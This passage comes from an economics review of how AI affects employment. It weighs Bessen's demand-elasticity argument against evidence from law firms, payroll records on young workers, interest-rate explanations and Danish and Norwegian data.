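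If firms kept most of the gain, little of it reached buyers, and lower prices cannot explain much of the growth in output. However, the calculation compares pay with real output, which leaves out price changes. If prices in the exposed industries had fallen by 5 percent, revenue would have risen by only about 4.5 percent, roughly in line with pay, and labor's share would have stayed about the same. The 29 percent figure therefore points to low pass-through only if prices did not fall much, and the published results do not show whether they did.

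Makridis and Johnston also found that the employment gains occurred in states where many people change jobs, with almost none in states with low turnover. So even if demand grows, an industry may not add jobs where workers are slow to move into them.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* (2025), Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues separated AI's effects on particular occupations from its effects on the firms that employ people in them. They used résumés and job postings from 2010 to 2023 to identify which firms were adopting AI and for what purpose, then measured how closely each use matched the tasks of each occupation. Successful firms may be more likely to adopt AI, so the researchers predicted each firm's adoption from the growth of AI staff at other companies it usually hires from.

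A one standard deviation rise in an occupation's average exposure to AI cut its share of the firm's employment by about 14 percent. But when AI affected only some of an occupation's tasks, workers could shift to the others, and a one standard deviation rise in how unevenly exposure was spread across tasks raised the occupation's share by about 8 percent. Together, the two effects reduced employment in highly exposed occupations by about 3.5 percent relative to the least exposed ones in the same firm. Firms that used AI also grew faster, which slightly more than offset this loss.

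This is close to the mechanism Bessen describes. But firms that adopt AI may again be growing partly by taking business from rivals. Food preparation workers, for instance, lost employment share even though AI hardly affects their tasks, because their employers did not use AI and grew more slowly. The data also mostly predate generative AI, which can do a wider range of tasks and so may leave workers fewer tasks to shift to.

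### Legal services

Legal work is a useful comparison with software because much of it is drafting and research that AI can do, but prices at the top of the market have risen. Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026) report in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* that revenue at the 100 largest American law firms grew 13 percent in 2025. Hourly rates at those firms rose about 9 percent, while billable hours at 50 of them grew only 0.1 percent.

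Zhang and colleagues, who work for a company that makes legal AI benchmarks, offer a model in which better AI can raise a leading firm's price. AI helps cheaper firms handle routine matters, so the clients who care most about price move that work to them. The clients who stay are less sensitive to price, so the leading firm earns more by charging them more. Midsize firms' hours grew roughly 5 percent in the second half of 2025, which is consistent with such a shift. But Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that clients were already moving work to cheaper firms before generative AI. The rise in average rates may also partly reflect a change in the kind of work that remains.

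Demand from individuals changed more clearly. For nearly two decades, between 9.5 and 12.1 percent of federal civil cases not brought by prisoners involved someone without a lawyer. In fiscal 2025 the share reached 16.8 percent. Zhang and colleagues compared these cases with prisoners' petitions in the same court districts and found a relative increase of 6.6 percentage points, or 5.7 after allowing for earlier trends. The increase was large in civil rights suits, where the complaint takes a lot of writing, and small in contract and labor cases.

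If AI caused this increase, it shows that a lower cost can raise demand sharply without creating work for the occupation. People who could not afford a lawyer can now draft their own complaints, so more cases reach court without anyone hiring a lawyer to write the complaint. The increase also doesn't seem to have taken much work from lawyers so far. Between fiscal 2022 and 2025, cases with a self-represented party rose 86 percent, from 22,234 to 41,377. Other cases rose 21 percent but were still 3 percent below their 2019 level.

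Households' spending on legal services, adjusted for inflation, was 12.1 percent above its 2010–2019 trend in 2025. Most of that gap opened before ChatGPT, since spending was already 8.9 percent above trend in 2022. Lawyer employment has not boomed. The number of lawyers at law firms was 4.1 percent above its earlier trend in 2024, down from 7.9 percent in 2022, and the number working directly for other companies was 13.6 percent below its trend.

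AI may not yet be good enough to change the amount of legal labor much. On a benchmark of complete legal tasks from the company Harvey, the best system met every requirement on about 25 percent of tasks in October 2026, up from about 7 percent in May. Because systems have improved so quickly, employment data that end in 2024 are weak evidence of the effect of current ones.

### Elasticity by occupation

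Good estimates of demand exist for very few occupations, so OpenAI tried asking a language model for them. In *The AI jobs transition framework*, Richmond (2026) gave the company's GPT-5.4 a description of each of 921 occupations. For each one, the model identified what the occupation produces and estimated how much more of it buyers would want over the next two to three years if its price fell by 10 percent and its quality stayed the same, which gives ε.

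Richmond combined these answers with ratings of how much of the work AI can do and how far the job needs a person, for example because the law requires one. The result is a division of American jobs into four groups:

| Group | Share of jobs | Change in unemployment rate, early 2024 to early 2026 (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Likely to grow with AI | 12% | +0.3 |
| Likely to reorganize, perhaps with fewer workers | 24% | +0.3 |
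| At higher risk of automation | 18% | +0.3 |
| Likely to change less in the short term | 46% | +0.6 |

So far the groups do not predict unemployment. It rose most among people in the jobs expected to change least, and by the same amount in each of the other three groups. Richmond presents the groups as showing where pressure may appear rather than forecasting job losses, and two years may be too short for a test.

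GPT-5.4 put software developers and graphic designers among the occupations with the most elastic demand, and firefighters among the least. Its estimates for teachers ranged from 0.3 to 0.45. Richmond compares them with an elasticity of 0.72 from a study of Wisconsin teachers, and considers the model's estimates largely consistent with the economics literature. All these figures are below 1, which implies that cheaper teaching would not add teaching jobs. But the model's estimates are only about half the Wisconsin figure, and the two may measure different things, because Richmond describes the Wisconsin figure in terms of labor, while GPT-5.4 estimated the demand for teaching.

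Errors of this size matter most for occupations where the elasticity of demand is close to 1. If the model's estimate is 0.8 and the true value is 0.3 higher, at 1.1, demand is elastic rather than inelastic, and the forecast changes from fewer jobs to more. The model's training text also includes economists' opinions, so its estimate that software demand is elastic is not independent evidence for Bessen's view. The estimates may help researchers choose which occupations to study, but they are too rough to predict whether a particular occupation will gain jobs.

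Better estimates would need price and sales records for many products, including price changes not caused by demand. Governments do not collect such data fast enough to keep up with AI. *Will we know when AI is taking our jobs?* (Yank-Jacobs, 2026) reports that the economist Alex Imas has called for a "Manhattan Project" to gather more economic data in real time.

AI companies have detailed data on the demand for AI itself. Appel and colleagues studied a million exchanges from August 2025 in which businesses used Anthropic's Claude models through their own software. Businesses used Claude more for expensive tasks than for cheap ones. But among otherwise similar tasks, a 1 percent higher cost went with 0.29 percent less use, which implies that a 10 percent price cut would raise use by only about 3 percent.

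It would be a mistake to put this 0.29 into Bessen's model as ε. A law firm's demand for AI is different from its clients' demand for legal advice. If labor and AI are a firm's only costs and labor's share of cost is s, the standard formulas imply that a 1 percent fall in the price of AI raises the firm's use of AI by

s · σ + (1 − s) · ε percent

When AI makes up only 1 percent of costs, this is 0.99 · σ + 0.01 · ε. Even if demand for the firm's product had an elasticity of 3, it would add only 0.03 to the total. A low figure for AI use would therefore mostly reflect a low σ. That would be good news for employment, because it would mean that firms do not readily replace people with AI when it gets cheaper. The 0.29 is weak evidence even for that, because it comes from comparing different tasks at one point in time. A task costs more when Claude has to read or write more text, and businesses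 may use Claude less for such tasks for reasons unrelated to cost.

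## Employment in occupations exposed to AI

Most research on AI and jobs sorts workers by occupation, because payroll records and household surveys list each person's job. Bessen's model is about industries, each of which sells a product at a price. The same occupation can exist in many industries. Accountants, for example, work in hospitals, banks and steelworks as well as accounting firms. Most occupation studies also lack data on prices and output, so they test his argument only indirectly.

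The same tool can raise an occupation's employment in one industry and lower it in another. In the earlier formula, a 1 percent productivity gain changes employment by s · ε + (1 − s) · σ − 1 percent. Here, s is accountants' share of their employer's costs, and σ measures how easily the employer can swap accountants for other inputs. Suppose ε is 2 and σ is 0.3 in every industry. If accountants make up 60 percent of an accounting firm's costs, the firm employs 0.32 percent more of them. If they make up 2 percent of a hospital's costs, the hospital employs 0.67 percent fewer, because cheaper bookkeeping hardly lowers the price of an operation. A national count of accountants combines both industries, so a fall in the count does not prove that demand for the products is inelastic.

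### Young workers in American payrolls

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP, whose clients employ over 26 million Americans. Each month, they tracked 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers at firms that stayed in the records from January 2021 to June 2026. Their main measure of AI exposure comes from the language model GPT-4, which rated whether AI could at least halve the time each task takes without loss of quality. They ranked occupations by these ratings and split them into fifths.

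Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment in the sample grew about 6 percent overall and about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth. Brynjolfsson and colleagues see no sign of widespread job losses in these totals.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew about 10 percent in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). By the same measure, the gap was 15 percent in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed fifths grew about 10 percent.

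A gap this large hardly affects total employment because so few workers are aged 22 to 25. They made up less than a tenth of the sample, and about 57 percent of them worked in the two most exposed fifths. Even if nobody else filled the missing jobs, the shortfall would be at most about 1.2 percent of employment in the sample (0.10 · 0.57 · 21 percent).

The gap opened mainly because employers hired fewer young people. Young workers became less likely to quit or lose their jobs after 2022, and this drop was at least as large in highly exposed occupations as in those with little exposure.

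The decline also varies with how people use AI. Anthropic publishes data on the tasks people bring to its Claude models and whether they hand each task over or work on it with the model. Brynjolfsson and colleagues included both kinds of use, and overall use, in one regression. Where handing over was one standard deviation more common, employment growth was 9.8 percentage points lower among workers aged 22 to 25 and 3.6 points lower among those aged 26 to 30, with no clear difference after 40. Where collaborative use was more common, growth was slightly faster after 40, with no clear difference among young workers. This is suggestive evidence that AI replaces junior work, but the usage data describe only what Claude's users do, and people can hand over tasks without their employers cutting jobs.

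Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. When they control for the share of college graduates in each occupation, the difference between the most and least exposed fifths shrinks from 18 to 9 percentage points. Education may be a separate cause, for instance if the pandemic left graduates less well prepared, in which case 9 points is the better estimate. Education may also matter because AI is good at the written knowledge that colleges teach, in which case 18 points is the better estimate.

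The gap is also much smaller in national data. Between 2022 and 2024 it was 13 percentage points in the ADP sample but 2 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero, in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. In professional, information and financial services the gaps were similar, at 23 points in the ADP sample and 21 in the national survey. But in education, health and public administration, young workers in the most exposed occupations fell 7 points behind in the ADP sample and moved about 25 points ahead in the national survey. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights survey responses may explain about half of that lead.

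### Interest rates and other causes

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared, and had raised them by more than 5 percentage points by the summer of 2023. Iscenko and Curto Millet's *Looking for the Ladder* (2026) points out that job postings in exposed occupations were already falling faster than in other occupations in 2022. The two economists, who work at Google, think the timing fits interest rates better than AI. Axios' *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (2026) summarizes their explanation for the age gap. In a slowdown, firms stop hiring and fewer people quit, so newcomers find no openings while people who already have jobs keep them.

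Other data on timing support the same conclusion. The New York Fed's blog, *Liberty Street Economics*, reports that job postings for more and less exposed occupations began to diverge before 2022, and that the gap stabilized after 2023. If AI were gradually displacing workers, the gap should have kept growing.

*AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* adds evidence from unemployment insurance claims. People in exposed occupations are usually much less likely to claim benefits than other workers, but this gap began to shrink in early 2022. The change closely tracked the Federal Reserve's interest rate. Once the regression allowed exposed occupations to respond differently to that rate, the period after ChatGPT's release explained almost nothing more.

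Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested the same idea and got the opposite result. They controlled for how strongly employment in each occupation had responded to interest rates in the past, and the estimated gap for young workers stayed at 18 points. Neither test is decisive. The measure of past responses uses data from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, such as construction, so it may miss how the 2022 increases affected office work. The regression in the unemployment study can hardly separate the effects of interest rates from those of AI, because rates rose just as AI began to spread and stayed high for some time afterward. Unemployment claims also leave out most graduates who never found a first job.

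In the most recent payroll data, the gap for young workers kept widening through June 2026 even though interest rates had come down, which suggests a cause that has outlasted the rate increases. A correction after the pandemic doesn't fully explain the gap either. Young workers in the most exposed occupations gained about 13 percentage points on those in the least exposed ones by mid-2020 and have since lost about 30. By November 2022 they were back near their level of 2018 and 2019, so about 17 points of the loss came after the earlier gain had disappeared.

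Yet graduates were already struggling before ChatGPT, which is hard to attribute to AI. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* reports that, in a sample of more than 10 million LinkedIn profiles, people who graduated from 2021 onward entered exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier graduates, and that the difference appeared before late 2022. After ChatGPT, graduates whose courses covered more material that AI can handle found work sooner, and earned more in their first job if they entered a highly exposed occupation. These results make a collapse in demand for what they had learned seem unlikely.

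A review of this research from Brookings, a Washington think tank, describes the evidence as inconclusive and claims of harm to particular groups as premature. One reason is that different measures of AI exposure rank occupations differently. Several clerical occupations, for example, rank high on measures of what AI could do but low on measures of how much people use it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues partly answer this objection. Using five other measures, they still find that employment of young workers fell 10 to 13 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

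The review's other objection is that exposed occupations may also differ in how much firms over-hired during the pandemic, how easily people can do the work from home, and how much they depend on tariffs or immigrant labor. This objection is harder to answer because switching to another exposure measure does not help if every measure identifies much the same desk jobs.

### Firms that use AI

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by comparing firms that use AI with firms that do not. In late 2024, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces, drawn from 11 highly exposed occupations that included software developers, accountants and customer support specialists. They linked the workers' answers to government records of pay and hours.

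Early-career employment had also fallen in several of these occupations in Denmark. But young workers' share of jobs had fallen no more at workplaces that encouraged staff to use chatbots than at other workplaces, and the estimate rules out a difference larger than a third of a percentage point. About 43 percent of workplaces encouraged chatbot use, so this encouragement could explain at most 0.14 points (0.43 · 0.33) of a total fall of about 0.6 points. Total hours did not change measurably, and the estimates rule out effects above 2 percent.

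This is strong evidence that chatbots did not directly displace young Danes before 2025. It would miss effects that reach every firm at once, such as a hiring freeze at firms without chatbots that expect AI to improve. The records also end in December 2024, and AI systems have become far more capable since.

The Danish result leaves the elasticity of demand uncertain. Most chatbot users said they spent the time they saved on other tasks at work. If this raised output while hours stayed the same, sales grew as fast as productivity, as they do in Bessen's model when ε is 1. If workers overestimated the time they saved, there was little extra output to sell, and the result is not evidence about demand. Humlum and Vestergaard had firms' revenue figures only up to 2022, so they could not check which explanation was right.

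In *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?*, Chandar and Klein Teeselink (2026) found a change at firms that adopted AI. They analyzed 1.25 billion job postings and 154 million employment records from 41 countries, and inferred adoption from advertisements for jobs involving generative AI. They compared foreign affiliates of companies that had adopted AI with similar affiliates of other companies, using a method meant to separate the effect of adoption from firms' reasons for adopting.

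Juniors' share of the workforce fell at the adopters' affiliates, mainly because the number of senior workers grew. If an affiliate with 30 juniors and 70 seniors hires 10 more seniors, the junior share drops from 30 to 27 percent without anyone losing a job. Chandar and Klein Teeselink also found suggestive evidence that total employment and productivity grew modestly.

Growing firms that still need people fit Bessen's account well, but as in the earlier studies of firms, some of that growth may have come from taking business from rivals. The result is also a reason not to assume that a lower share of junior workers means fewer junior jobs, although the number of young workers in exposed occupations did fall in the ADP sample.

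### Unemployment and job finding

National statistics show little effect of AI on employment so far. In an analysis dated October 14, 2026, the Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research center, found no connection between its measures of AI use and employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). *Has AI Widened Employment Gaps?* (Hernæs and Kostøl, 2026) used records of all private-sector jobs in Norway. From October 2022 to February 2026, employment grew 0.1 percent in the most exposed occupations and 0.3 percent in the least exposed.

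These findings are compatible with a large gap among the young, since a shortfall of about 1 percent of all jobs is easy to miss in a national total. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) challenges that gap more directly. It found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026, compared with either older graduates or young people without degrees. The result did not change when the count included people who wanted a job but were not looking for one. But a graduate who hoped to be a programmer and took a job in a shop is not counted as unemployed, whereas the ADP data would show one fewer job in an exposed occupation.

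In *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation*, Federal Reserve economists Ahn and Carollo (2026) found a clearer effect in a narrower group. They looked at occupations such as software development, bookkeeping and data entry, in which AI could help with at least three-quarters of the tasks. Between the end of 2022 and May 2026, the unemployment rate in this group rose 1.4 percentage points, compared with 0.4 to 0.6 points in less exposed groups. The group makes up only 4 percent of the labor force, so the rise added less than 0.1 point to the national rate.

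As in the payroll data, the main change was in hiring. Unemployed people from the most exposed occupations became less likely to find work, while the risk of losing a job in those occupations rose only slightly more than in others. From about 2025, people who stayed in these jobs also reported more changes in what they did at work, which suggests that firms were reorganizing tasks.

Ahn and Carollo attribute much of the weaker job finding to AI. They think a general slowdown is an unlikely cause because slowdowns usually hit workers less exposed to AI harder. That argument is weaker if the slowdown was concentrated in office work, as it may have been after the interest rate increases of 2022. Ahn and Carollo also found that job finding recovered somewhat in early 2026 among exposed workers in industries that use a lot of AI. They think this may reflect less uncertainty about the economy and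 about what AI can do.

### Why the young fall behind

The age gap does not measure the elasticity of demand, ε. Junior and senior accountants in the same firm serve the same clients, so when the firm's sales grow by 10 percent, demand for both kinds of work grows too. The number of juniors equals output multiplied by the junior labor per unit of output, and the same holds for seniors. Output therefore cancels out of the ratio of juniors to seniors, and the effect of ε cancels with it.

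For example, suppose AI cuts the junior labor needed for each unit of output by 25.8 percent and the senior labor by 8.3 percent.

| Growth in output | Change in juniors | Change in seniors | Juniors relative to seniors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −11% | +10% | −19% |
| 5% | −22% | −4% | −19% |

The first row roughly matches the ADP figures for exposed occupations. If demand is less elastic and output grows only 5 percent, employment is lower in both groups, but the gap between them stays the same because it depends on how far AI replaces each group's work.

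If AI caused the gap, it must therefore replace junior work more easily than senior work. Cheaper AI adds jobs for a group when ε exceeds that group's σ. If ε were 2, juniors with a σ of 4 would lose jobs and seniors with a σ of 0.5 would gain them. Software may be an example, as the total number of developers has grown since 2022, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a decline among the youngest. Bessen could be right about the occupation as a whole even while newcomers struggle to enter it.

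This reasoning assumes that firms can adjust both groups equally fast. But firms often adjust by hiring more or fewer people, which affects newcomers most. Suppose a firm of 100 people wants to add 5 a year while 10 leave, so it hires 15. If it later wants to add only 2, and only 6 leave, it hires 8. The firm is still growing, but newcomers have about half as many openings. Weak demand can therefore create an age gap for several years even if AI replaces no junior work. High interest rates could have this effect, and so could AI if it raised productivity faster than sales.

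Brynjolfsson and colleagues offer some evidence against this explanation. They found a similar gap in jobs that do not require a degree and among workers aged 18 to 21. In both groups, exposed and less exposed occupations are more alike in how much they depend on new entrants, so a general hiring freeze should affect them more equally. A freeze confined to exposed occupations could still produce the gap.

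### Patterns that would test the demand argument

A better test of Bessen's argument would compare occupations in which AI does a similar share of the work but the elasticity of demand for the product differs. Where AI lowers prices, employment should fall less or grow more if demand is elastic. Researchers would need to estimate the elasticities beforehand, because calling demand elastic only after jobs have grown would make the argument impossible to refute. The test may work better with experienced workers, since the number of young workers depends heavily on hiring and on how easily AI replaces them.

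Bessen's argument would be weaker if employment held up equally well in occupations with elastic and inelastic demand after similar price cuts. Heavy job losses where prices had fallen and sales had risen sharply would also count against it, because they would mean that AI's substitution for workers matters more than demand. Job growth without lower prices or better products would not support it, since something other than AI could be raising sales. Even Johnston and Makridis, who measured output, did not observe prices.

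Comparing one occupation across industries would also help test Bessen's argument, which implies that accountants should do better in accounting firms, where their productivity has a large effect on the price, than in hospitals, where it has almost none. In the American Community Survey, young workers in exposed occupations lost ground in professional and financial services and gained it in education, health and public administration, which is a first hint that the industry matters. But if labor costs make up a larger share of the price in professional services, falling prices would produce the opposite pattern. Public budgets and an aging population may explain the gains in schools and hospitals better than any response to cheaper work.
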